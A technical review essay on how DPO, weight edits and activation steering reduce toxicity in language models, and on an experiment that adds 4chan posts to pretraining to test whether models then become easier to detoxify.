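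To find the neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations for 561,808 labelled online comments. The probe classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction and looked at which words each vector promotes. One promotes swear words, another promotes words like "idiots" and "stupid", and another promotes sexual terms. Toxicity in GPT-2 therefore seems to consist of several related features.

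The team tested whether these vectors affect the output by subtracting them from the last layer's activations while the model generated text. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to provoke toxic text.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the main direction shared by the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
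| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

The researchers chose the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity would be about the same as after DPO. At that strength, simple activation steering with the probe achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues prepared 24,576 pairs of continuations for DPO training, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while PPLM steered it towards toxicity. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs.

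Preference training barely changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. A similarity of 0.99 would still allow a vector to turn by 8 degrees, but the average difference was also tiny, below 0.00001 in norm. The toxic value vectors were still there and still corresponded to the same words. They fired less because the activations reaching them had shifted away from the region that triggers them.

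The shift came from many small changes in earlier layers, where the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. Most neurons there are inactive on any given prompt, so their activations are slightly negative. Multiplying a value vector's change by a negative activation reverses it, so these neurons push the output in the direction of the shift. For example, a neuron with an activation of −0.1 whose value vector moves by −0.01 along that direction adds +0.001 along it, and 1,000 such neurons add 1.

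Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic features without removing them. They also brought the toxic behaviour back, which is stronger evidence for that conclusion than the similarity of the weights. The conference version of their paper also covers a larger model, Llama2-7B.

The experiment's design may have made the 128 vectors look more important than they are. The probe that identified them also guided PPLM to generate the rejected continuations, so DPO trained the model against text produced by pushing along the probe's direction. One would expect this training to reduce the activity of neurons aligned with that direction. Training against toxic text written by people might have changed the model differently.

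### A few neurons explain little of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a later team that includes Lee, tested how much the toxic neurons contribute. An early version of their paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed only 31.8% of the fall in toxicity to these neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found an even smaller share in four models. The team used activation patching, which sets chosen neurons to their average post-DPO activations while the original model writes, and leaves the rest alone. If those neurons explain DPO's effect, patching them should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

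The prompts were the same 1,199, but Detoxify did the scoring, so GPT-2 Medium starts from 0.545 here instead of 0.453.

| Change | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch all neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
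| Shift 55% of neurons by 1%, without DPO | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The original explanation was based on GPT-2, the model it fits best.

The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction before and after DPO. In every model, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. They sorted the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Lee and colleagues had considered only active neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity.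 These make up 7% of the neurons that moved away from toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and 25% to 30% in the other models.

The four groups are partly a product of the method, since two yes-or-no questions divide any set of neurons into four, and the team had already selected neurons that moved away from toxicity. Unsurprisingly, patching these neurons sometimes beats DPO, because the patch leaves out all the neurons that DPO moved the wrong way.

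The last row of the table is a better test because it uses nothing from the DPO model. The program changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those of neurons that point towards toxicity and raising those of neurons that point away from it. This matched DPO in Llama and did better in the other three models. Which method harmed general performance more depends on the measure. In Llama, DPO raised the loss on Wikipedia text from 1.94 to 2.69, while the activation shift raised it only to 1.96. But the shift reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the real ones more than DPO did.

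Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful capability, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose it. However, their whole analysis depends on a single toxic direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so grouping the neurons by their alignment with toxicity no longer made sense.

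### Removing directions instead of neurons

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They attribute this to other neurons that can produce the same words. A value vector that makes swear words less likely makes them more likely when its activation is negative, and combinations of harmless-looking vectors can add up to a toxic one.

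Duan and colleagues remove a set of toxic directions from the weights. If a feed-forward block would add (3, 1) to the activations and the toxic direction is (1, 0), the edited block adds (0, 1), whichever neurons are active. They report that this reduces toxicity much more than DPO does and preserves general ability. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) describes an earlier method of this kind, which reduced toxicity about as much as DPO but used 500 training pairs instead of DPO's 2,000.

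Duan and colleagues also argue that all layers share the same toxic directions. They added 100 times a middle layer's toxic direction to the average activations of an early layer and a late one, and both results translated into swear words. But they used the same output vectors to translate every layer's activations, so adding that much could produce swear words however the layer itself represents toxicity. The close match between the toxic directions of some neighbouring layers is better evidence, though other layers differed. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* also describes toxicity as spread across layers. After its first attempt at unlearning gave poor results, it used an objective that covers several layers.

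### Where toxicity is located

If toxicity had a fixed location in a model, developers could edit that part. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for such a location in five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the activations separately for 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts, then added up the absolute differences between the two averages. They also compared how strongly the two kinds of prompt affect the gradients in each layer.

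The location of the largest differences varied by model. They were in the early feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5 and in early layers of both kinds in TinyLlama, but in Llama-3.2-3B the gradient method identified layers 19 to 23, near the end. The abstract places toxicity mainly in early feed-forward layers and the conclusion calls it localised, but the results section describes it as dispersed and hard to localise, which fits the data better.

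A large difference in an early layer may also have little to do with writing toxic text, because early layers mostly reflect the words the model has just read, and toxic prompts contain different words from neutral ones. Editing the weights is more informative. Changes to feed-forward blocks cut the share of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama, while changes to attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively.

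Those figures come from PolyGuard, a safety classifier. With Llama Guard, another classifier, the baseline rates were 25 to 40 points lower, and the attention edits reduced them. The strongest edit brought Llama's rate to zero on both classifiers, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297, so the model was no longer writing coherent text. Beniwal and Singh did not compare models before and after DPO, so their results are evidence about how widely toxicity is spread inside a model, but not about whether training bypasses it.

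In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared models at different stages of training, but they studied compliance with harmful requests, including requests for hate speech, rather than toxicity scores. They used W · ∂L/∂W, where L is the loss on a harmful response, to estimate how much each weight W contributes to that response. They then set the most important weights to zero, sparing those that matter for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful responses and did little other damage, except that the model refused more harmless requests.

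This separation was much clearer in models with safety training than in base models. In OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, it first extended beyond refusal behavior at the DPO stage. Preference training therefore seems to do more than bypass mechanisms it leaves unchanged, and it may also gather the weights that harmful responses depend on into a smaller, more separate set. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that extra training of any kind could contribute to this, but a Mistral model with instruction training and no explicit safety training did not show the separation.

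The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so recognising harm and producing it evidently depend on largely different weights. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they kept toxic sentences out of the loss.

These studies are consistent with Lee and colleagues' central claim that DPO leaves much of the toxic capability in place and that someone can bring it back. They are also consistent with the claim that the change is spread thinly over many weights, but not with the idea that DPO works mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons. The evidence covers only DPO and similar training, so it does not rule out that direct edits to the weights remove more of the capability.

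### Two readings

If post-training only masks the toxicity a model has learned, one response is to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this indirectly, with experiments on how text about AI affects a model's later behaviour. The effects of the pretraining data lasted through post-training and through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. That further training also did not bring back suppressed behaviour, so the suppression may last better in ordinary use than Yang and colleagues fear.

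In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite Lee and colleagues as a major inspiration. If post-training can hardly eliminate a model's knowledge of toxicity, they ask, why should developers not "strengthen it in the first place"?

DPO leaves behind features that help the model write toxic text, but steering needs a clear way to recognise it, and their argument moves quickly from one to the other. Ordinary pretraining on toxic text strengthens both abilities. None of the DPO studies varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining, so they cannot show that a larger share makes correction easier.

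Giving the same correction to models trained on different shares of toxic text would help separate the two readings, if researchers compared the models at an equal loss of general ability. They would also have to measure toxicity again after hostile prompts and further training, since a model with a low score could still be very capable of producing toxic text. It would also be useful to test a model trained with Wang and colleagues' masked loss. If it could be steered as well as a model trained on toxic text in the ordinary way, the benefit would come from recognising toxicity, and the model would not need to learn to write it.

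The two readings could also both be right. A model with more toxic pretraining might be the least toxic when its steering is on and the most toxic when it is off. A company that runs the model on its own servers could accept that, but a developer who publishes the weights can't control whether users keep the steering.

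## Adding 4chan posts to the training data: what the base models learned

To test whether developers should strengthen a model's knowledge of toxicity, Li and colleagues pretrained a series of small language models on a fixed amount of filtered web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum. The DPO studies lacked a set of models trained on different amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more 4chan text generated more toxic text before any correction, but they were also better at recognising it.

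The team first used a tiny artificial model to test whether a feature's direction becomes more separate from those of other features when the training data contains more examples of that feature.

### A model with more features than dimensions

The toy model was trained on sequences from three Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol based on the current one. The chains use the same four symbols in different orders. For example, one might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. To predict whether B or C follows an A, the model must also represent which chain produced the sequence.

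Each chain can produce four sequences, and Li and colleagues treat each sequence as a feature, which makes 12 features in total. The model is a four-layer transformer whose activation for each symbol has only four dimensions, so some of the 12 feature directions must overlap.

The team used probes to find a direction v_i of length 1 for each feature i. The entanglement of the feature is then

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

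The absolute value matters because two opposite directions are as entangled as two identical ones. Pushing against the first feature would strengthen the second.

For example, if three features lie in a plane along lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If instead one points straight up and the other two lie 10 degrees above and below the horizontal, the upright feature's entanglement drops to cos 80° = 0.17, but that of the other two rises to cos 20° = 0.94. When space is limited, making one feature easier to edit can make others harder to edit.

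### The lowest possible entanglement

The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, limits how evenly directions can spread. For N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

With N = 12 and M = 4, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't spread that evenly, and even in the best arrangement the largest value is 0.5.

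Li and colleagues correctly apply the bound to the average entanglement as well, but they treat this as following from the bound on the largest, and a bound on the largest value does not in general limit the average. The Welch argument shows that the squared similarity between two different features, averaged over all pairs, is at least 8/44. No similarity exceeds the entanglement of either feature in the pair, so (v_i · v_j)² ≤ E_i E_j. The average of E_i E_j over all pairs is therefore also at least 8/44. This average can't exceed the square of the average entanglement, so the average entanglement is at least 0.43.

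### What happened to the rare chain

The team made one chain rarer than the other two and varied how much data it contributed. They trained the model ten times on each dataset, with different random seeds. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than the other features. Their entanglement fell sharply as the chain's data increased, approaching the other features' average of around 0.8.

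By analogy, adding toxic text to a filtered corpus should make toxicity less entangled with more common features.

The toy result supports a limited version of this. The rare features' entanglement fell only to the level of the common ones, so the extra data helped by making up for a shortage, and adding more might not help further. Even the common features were far more entangled than they had to be. The model may also have failed to learn the rare chain when it had little data, in which case the drop in entanglement reflects learning the feature rather than separating it from others. If so, the result may not apply to a language model trained on billions of words of web text, which has certainly learned something about insults.

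### The training runs

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used the design of OLMo-1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added 4chan text in six proportions, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors.

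These models are lightly trained. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the released OLMo-1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as these models.

The models may also be smaller than their name suggests. Li and colleagues describe a network with 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers, while Groeneveld and colleagues list 16 layers and 2,048 numbers for OLMo-1B. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), an OLMo model with 16 layers and 1,024 numbers has 371 million parameters, so a 24-layer version would have roughly half a billion. Either the description is wrong or the models are about half the stated size. All the models in the experiment share the same design, so comparisons between them are unaffected, but their size matters for how far the results extend to larger models.

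The percentages are also unclear. The largest mixture has 5.6 billion more tokens than the smallest, which is 22% of the largest mixture's total or 28% of the C4 text. Neither matches the reported 25%. The total should be 26.8 billion tokens if 25% is a share of the total, or 25.1 billion if it is relative to the C4 text. For the 10% mixture, the two readings differ by less than one percentage point.

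### How toxic the 4chan text is

Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, which is inaccurate for both datasets if toxicity means a high Perspective score.

The 4chan text comes from a dataset presented in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). The dataset contains 134.5 million posts in about 3.4 million threads from the "Politically Incorrect" board, known as /pol/, from June 2016 to November 2019. Posters are mostly anonymous and moderators remove little. Common subjects include elections, race and Jewish people, and much of the language is racist, antisemitic or misogynistic.

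Papasavva and colleagues scored the 97.7% of posts that contained text. On Perspective's main toxicity scale, 37% of these scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, so most of the board's posts are not toxic by that measure. On the severe toxicity scale, which reacts less to friendly swearing, 27% scored above 0.5.

Perspective probably misses some of the hate, because /pol/ users have their own slang, including coded antisemitic terms, and the classifier often fails on statements that depend on background knowledge. But the scores date from January 2020, before changes to the classifier that lowered scores on other old texts, so the newer version would probably flag fewer posts.

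C4 contains some toxic text too, so the model with "0%" toxic data was still trained on some, though none from 4chan. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training corpora including C4, used a different classifier and found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much toxic text each model read. If 0.6% of the C4 text and 37% of the 4chan text is toxic, then the share for the 10% mixture is

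0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 4.2%

| 4chan share | Estimated toxic share of all training text |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 9.7% |

The estimated toxic share of the 10% mixture is close to the shares in ordinary web corpora, which are 4.3% for GPT-2's training data and 4.1% for the Nvidia corpus. The comparison is loose because one figure counts documents, another counts long samples and the 4chan figure counts short posts. Toxic posts on /pol/ are also likely to be more hateful than a typical web page that scores 0.5. Still, the experiment may be better evidence about restoring roughly what the cleaning of C4 removed than about adding unusual amounts of toxic text. If the 10% model turns out to be easier to correct, that would be a better argument against strict filtering than for collecting hate speech.

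### What else 4chan adds

Posts from /pol/ differ from C4 pages in more than toxicity. They are conversational, full of slang, and constantly discuss politics and ethnicity. The average thread has about 40 posts, so the text also contains many replies. Any of these differences could change how a model writes or classifies comments about minority groups.

Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 mixed with civil forum posts, which would separate the effect of toxicity from that of genre. But Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Reddit text, and their results make it more likely that toxicity, rather than forum style, improved recognition in Li and colleagues' models.

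The models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total. The team added 4chan posts without removing any C4 text because, otherwise, any loss of ability could have come from having less clean text. But a model in the 25% group was trained on 28% more tokens than one in the 0% group, so an improvement might come partly from longer training. A control with the same amount of extra C4 text would settle this, and it would have taken no more compute than the runs the team did.

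### More toxic output before steering

To measure toxicity, the team sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the models' continuations with Perspective. The table compares the base models without steering. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Training text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
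| C4 and 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |

Adding 4chan text raised the toxicity score by 20% on ToxiGen and by 48% on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity kept rising up to the 20% mixture. The modest increase in total training text is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 points, so this part of the result is reliable. It also agrees with the filtering experiments, but the scores can't be compared with the toxicity probabilities reported there because the paper doesn't define them as either of the standard RealToxicityPrompts metrics.

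The C4-only model's score of 41.40 on ToxiGen is also high for a model whose makers consider its training text clean. Many of ToxiGen's statements tend to elicit hateful continuations, and Perspective's false alarms on identity words could raise every model's score. These false alarms would occur with or without 4chan text, which might also explain why the relative increase was smaller on ToxiGen.

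### General ability and detection

The extra 4chan text had little effect on general ability. Li and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks of reading, science and common sense, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%.

| 4chan share | Mean of eight benchmarks | BoolQ | MMLU, equal training tokens |
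|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 31.2% |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 31.5% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 32.1% |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.54 | 32.4% |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 32.8% |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 31.4% |

The model trained on the 10% mixture has a slightly lower mean score than the one trained on C4 alone only because of BoolQ, where it scores the same as random guessing. On the other seven benchmarks, both models average 0.51. BoolQ scores go up and down with no clear pattern, so the low score is probably noise.

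The MMLU column is the most informative because the team compared the models after the same number of training tokens. Models with more 4chan text had therefore read less C4 text, yet they scored no worse. Scores rose steadily up to 20% 4chan text, though only by 1.6 points in total. Li and colleagues suggest that 4chan adds linguistic variety. The safer conclusion is that replacing up to a quarter of the text with forum posts did not visibly harm these models.

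This may not hold for stronger models, because poor training text may do less harm to models that have learned little. The models here average about 52% on the eight benchmarks, while the released OLMo-1B averages 60.4% on the same benchmarks, according to Groeneveld and colleagues.

To test toxicity detection, the team showed each model four labeled examples from ToxiGen and asked whether a new statement was toxic. Accuracy rose consistently as the share of 4chan text increased, which fits what Longpre and colleagues found when they filtered toxic text out. Unlike the MMLU comparison, this one did not hold the number of training tokens equal.

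### What the probes found

Detection by prompting also depends on how well a model follows the format of the examples, so the team looked at the activations directly. They ran 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen statements through two models, one trained on C4 alone and one on the 25% mixture. For each attention head, they recorded the output at the last token and trained a probe on four fifths of the statements to separate toxic from harmless ones. They then measured the probe's accuracy on the remaining 1,792. The team describes the network as having 24 × 16 heads, which makes 384 probes per model.

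The average head's accuracy was about one point higher in the model trained with 4chan text. Li and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, presumably in percentage points, with p = 0.0002.

These two numbers are inconsistent under a standard test. An interval that narrow implies a standard error of about 0.13, which would put the difference seven standard errors from zero and make p far smaller than 0.0002. The paper doesn't name the test, but a permutation test might explain the mismatch. It shuffles the labels many times and counts how often chance produces a difference at least as large, so with 5,000 shuffles the p-value can't be much below 0.0002.

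A bigger problem is that the test seems to treat the attention heads as the sample. It can show that the improvement is unlikely to come from a few odd heads in these two models, but not how much two models trained on the same text would differ. The team had a second seed for each mixture, so they could have compared the two C4-only models. If those also differed by half a point or more, the result would look much weaker. The 25% model was also trained on 28% more text, which might produce a one-point gain even if none of the extra text were toxic.

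The distribution of accuracies matters more for steering than the average because inference-time intervention edits only the most accurate heads. The model trained with 4chan text had more highly accurate heads. If its best 30 heads separate toxic text much better, steering could improve even though the average head barely changed. Li and colleagues stress this point and test it with steering, but steering helped most at 10% 4chan data, and they probed only the 0% and 25% models.

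### Accuracy is not entanglement

The paper's abstract states that toxicity has a "less entangled linear representation" in models trained on more toxic text, but the team measured entanglement only in the toy model. In the language models, they measured probe accuracy, a different property.

Suppose, for example, that toxicity points along (1, 0) and informality along (0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.8. A text's activations are the sum of the directions for the features it has. A probe with weights (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.6 for toxicity and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for informality, so it can identify toxic texts perfectly, whether or not they are informal. But pushing 10 units against (1, 0) also moves the activations 8 units away from informality, and the probe's accuracy doesn't measure this overlap.

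High accuracy is still useful, because steering is unlikely to work well if no direction separates the two classes. But to support the claim about entanglement, the team would have to find directions for other features, such as informality, anger or the mention of particular groups, and measure their similarity to the toxicity direction in each model. No one can calculate the true maximum similarity, because thousands of features are unknown, but a fixed list of likely neighbours would allow a fair comparison between models.

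### The words nearest to the toxicity direction

In their last test, the team trained probes on the combined activations of each layer, using labelled online comments from Jigsaw, and took the direction from the most accurate layer. They then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lie closest to that direction.

By their count, about 6 of the 50 tokens were toxic for the C4-only model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text. The C4-only model's list includes "hate", "fool" and two offensive terms for ethnic groups, along with "gnu" and "WorldCat". The other model's list includes "stupid", "worst", "mock" and "dying", along with "wig" and "helm".

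The difference between 6 and 11 out of 50 could easily be due to chance, and the count depends on which words a reader considers toxic. Most tokens in both lists have no obvious connection to toxicity, so the nearest-word method gives only a rough idea of what either direction represents.

The second list contains "Jew" and "Jews", and the first contains "Gay", which suggests an unwanted association between toxicity and these groups. The words are not toxic in themselves, but Jewish people are a constant target of abuse on /pol/. If the toxicity direction does lie close to the words for a group, steering against it could also make the model less likely to mention that group. Training on more 4chan posts might strengthen this entanglement. Two short lists can't establish this, but they are the paper's only evidence about what else lies near the toxicity direction, and they don't clearly favour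 the model trained with 4chan text.

### Does frequency produce clear directions?

Li and colleagues present their work as an extension of research on factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues asked why models represent some facts linearly but not others. They studied relations such as that between a country and its largest city, and counted how often the two terms appeared together in the training data.

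If s is the model's representation of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the representation from which it predicts the object, "trumpet", then a relation is linear when one matrix W and one vector b satisfy

o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly all pairs in the relation. The team estimated W and b from eight examples. To test them, they used the approximation to edit a subject's representation so that the model would predict another pair's object, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

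The causality score correlated strongly with how often the pairs occurred together (r = 0.82). It was nearly always above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held at every stage of training the team examined.

This finding makes the 4chan hypothesis more plausible, since edits like these resemble steering and worked better for common relations. But it is only a correlation. Merullo and colleagues did not add or remove any text, and common relations may also be simpler or appear in more regular sentences. The 4chan experiment is stronger in this respect because it did change the training data. Merullo and colleagues also studied only facts and left looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for later work. Toxicity is even less like a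 fixed pair of terms than those associations are.

In one of the exceptions, OLMo-7B named the constellation of a given star with 84% accuracy after five examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. The average star-constellation pair had occurred together about 21 times. A model can therefore answer questions about something well without representing it in a way that simple edits can control, so better toxicity detection does not guarantee better steering.

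The thresholds are also a reason to doubt that larger models need added toxic text. Each threshold is a number of occurrences, not a share of the data. A pair's share stays about the same during training while its count grows, and the linear representation forms when the count is high enough. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on filtered text would only need to train for longer to form a linear representation of it.

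By the estimate above, the 10% model was trained on nearly 1 billion tokens of toxic text. A model trained on C4 alone would reach that amount after about 160 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the released OLMo-1B's training data. The thresholds were lower for OLMo-7B and GPT-J, so larger models may need even fewer examples, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to be sure.

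However, because of C4's word filter, longer training would supply more of the milder insults but very little of the worst language, and GPT-2, at least, seems to represent the two separately. Training the C4-only model for 160 billion tokens and repeating the probes would show whether it catches up.

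## Adding 4chan posts to the training data: whether steering then works better

Before any correction, the models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues then applied activation steering, a simple prompt and preference training to each model. With each method, the model trained on C4 with 10% 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. The size of the advantage depends on the test and on how much general ability the model loses when corrected.

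### The corrections and their results

The main correction was inference-time intervention (ITI), which subtracts a toxicity direction from the outputs of chosen attention heads as the model generates text. The team always edited the 30 most accurate of the 384 heads, with the strength α set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong).

They also tried a single prompt with an instruction to write respectful, unbiased text without toxic content or stereotypes. The models had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was just more text for them to continue.

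For supervised fine-tuning, the team used four general instruction datasets, one of them about code. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they used UltraFeedback, a large set of ranked answers to general requests. This post-training was less directly aimed at toxicity than that of Lee and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on pairs of toxic and civil continuations.

The table compares the C4-only model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is an average Perspective score from 0 to 100, and loss is the cross-entropy loss on a sample of ordinary web text.

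| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| ITI, weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| ITI, medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
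| ITI, strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The two models respond most differently to weak steering. It raised the loss by 0.03 in both, but it lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 10% model and by only 5 in the C4-only model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score fell by 26 points in the 10% model and by 6 in the C4-only model.

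Both prompted models had a loss of 2.62, so their toxicity can be compared directly. The 10% model was less toxic than the C4-only model by 3 points on ToxiGen and by 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. The prompt had almost no effect on the C4-only model's RealToxicityPrompts score. The team tried only one wording and did not test a neutral text of similar length and tone, so we don't know whether the models responded to the request itself or to its formal style.

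Under strong steering, the 10% model also resisted adversarial prompts slightly better than the C4-only model, though chance could explain the gap.

### Comparing the models at equal loss

At the same strength, ITI removed more toxicity from the 10% model than from the C4-only model, but it also increased its loss more. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.84. It raised the C4-only model's loss from 2.60 to 2.88, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.32.

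Comparing the models at the same steering strength, α, is not fair. ITI scales its shift to the spread of each attention head's outputs, so if training on 4chan text widens that spread, the same α moves the activations further.

A developer would rather know which model is less toxic at a given loss. With medium or strong steering, the closest match in loss is between the 10% model under medium steering (2.85) and the C4-only model under strong steering (2.88). The 10% model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

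To compare them at exactly the same loss, one can draw a straight line between two measured results. For the C4-only model at a loss of 2.85, the ToxiGen score would be

28.31 − (2.85 − 2.72)/(2.88 − 2.72) × (28.31 − 19.82) ≈ 21.4

The same calculation for RealToxicityPrompts gives 14.7. The next table shows the results of this calculation at four levels of loss. In each row, one model's scores are measured and the other's are interpolated. Li and colleagues do not report these interpolated figures.

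| Loss | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model's score is less than half the C4-only model's at every level. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage shrinks from nearly 4 points to nothing as steering gets stronger, and the last two rows are effectively ties. Each further rise in loss brought a smaller drop in toxicity, so the true values are probably a little below the straight-line estimates, and a difference of 0.4 is too small to be meaningful given that error.

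The 10% model has its clearest advantage when steering raises loss only slightly, which is also when a developer is most likely to use steering. A loss of 2.85 is a serious drawback. Medium steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.23, almost as much as the 0.25 gap on clean text in DeepMind's filtering experiment between a model and one with under a third as many parameters. Few developers would accept an increase that large to make a model more polite. Weak steering raises the 10% model's loss by 0.03, and at that strength the model does better on both tests.

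Two choices in the experiment limit this comparison. The team fixed the number of edited heads at 30, although developers normally tune it along with the steering strength, and a different number might have suited the C4-only model better. They also used only loss to measure general ability under steering. The paper lists low toxicity "without harming downstream performance" among its contributions, but its question-answering and reasoning scores all come from unsteered models.

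Loss may not capture all the damage steering does. *GAPS* (2026), which proposes a newer steering method, compares methods at matched toxicity levels using both perplexity and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, some methods kept much higher MMLU scores than others at the same toxicity, but in a smaller Qwen model the scores hardly differed. A similar test of the 4chan models would show whether the steered 10% model still answers questions as well as the steered C4-only model.

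### Why ITI gained more on ToxiGen

The gap between the two tests may come from how the team found the directions. The only head-by-head probes the paper describes used ToxiGen statements. If ITI used those probes, its directions suited ToxiGen's statements about minority groups better than the general web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Training the probes on a separate set of comments and repeating both tests would settle this.

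Another possible cause is that Perspective sometimes flags harmless text as toxic because it contains identity words. The words "Jew" and "Jews" lay close to the toxicity direction in the model trained with 4chan text. If steering made such a model mention Jewish people less often, its ToxiGen score would fall partly for that reason. That would be a poor outcome, because a model can avoid naming a minority without becoming more civil when it does discuss them.

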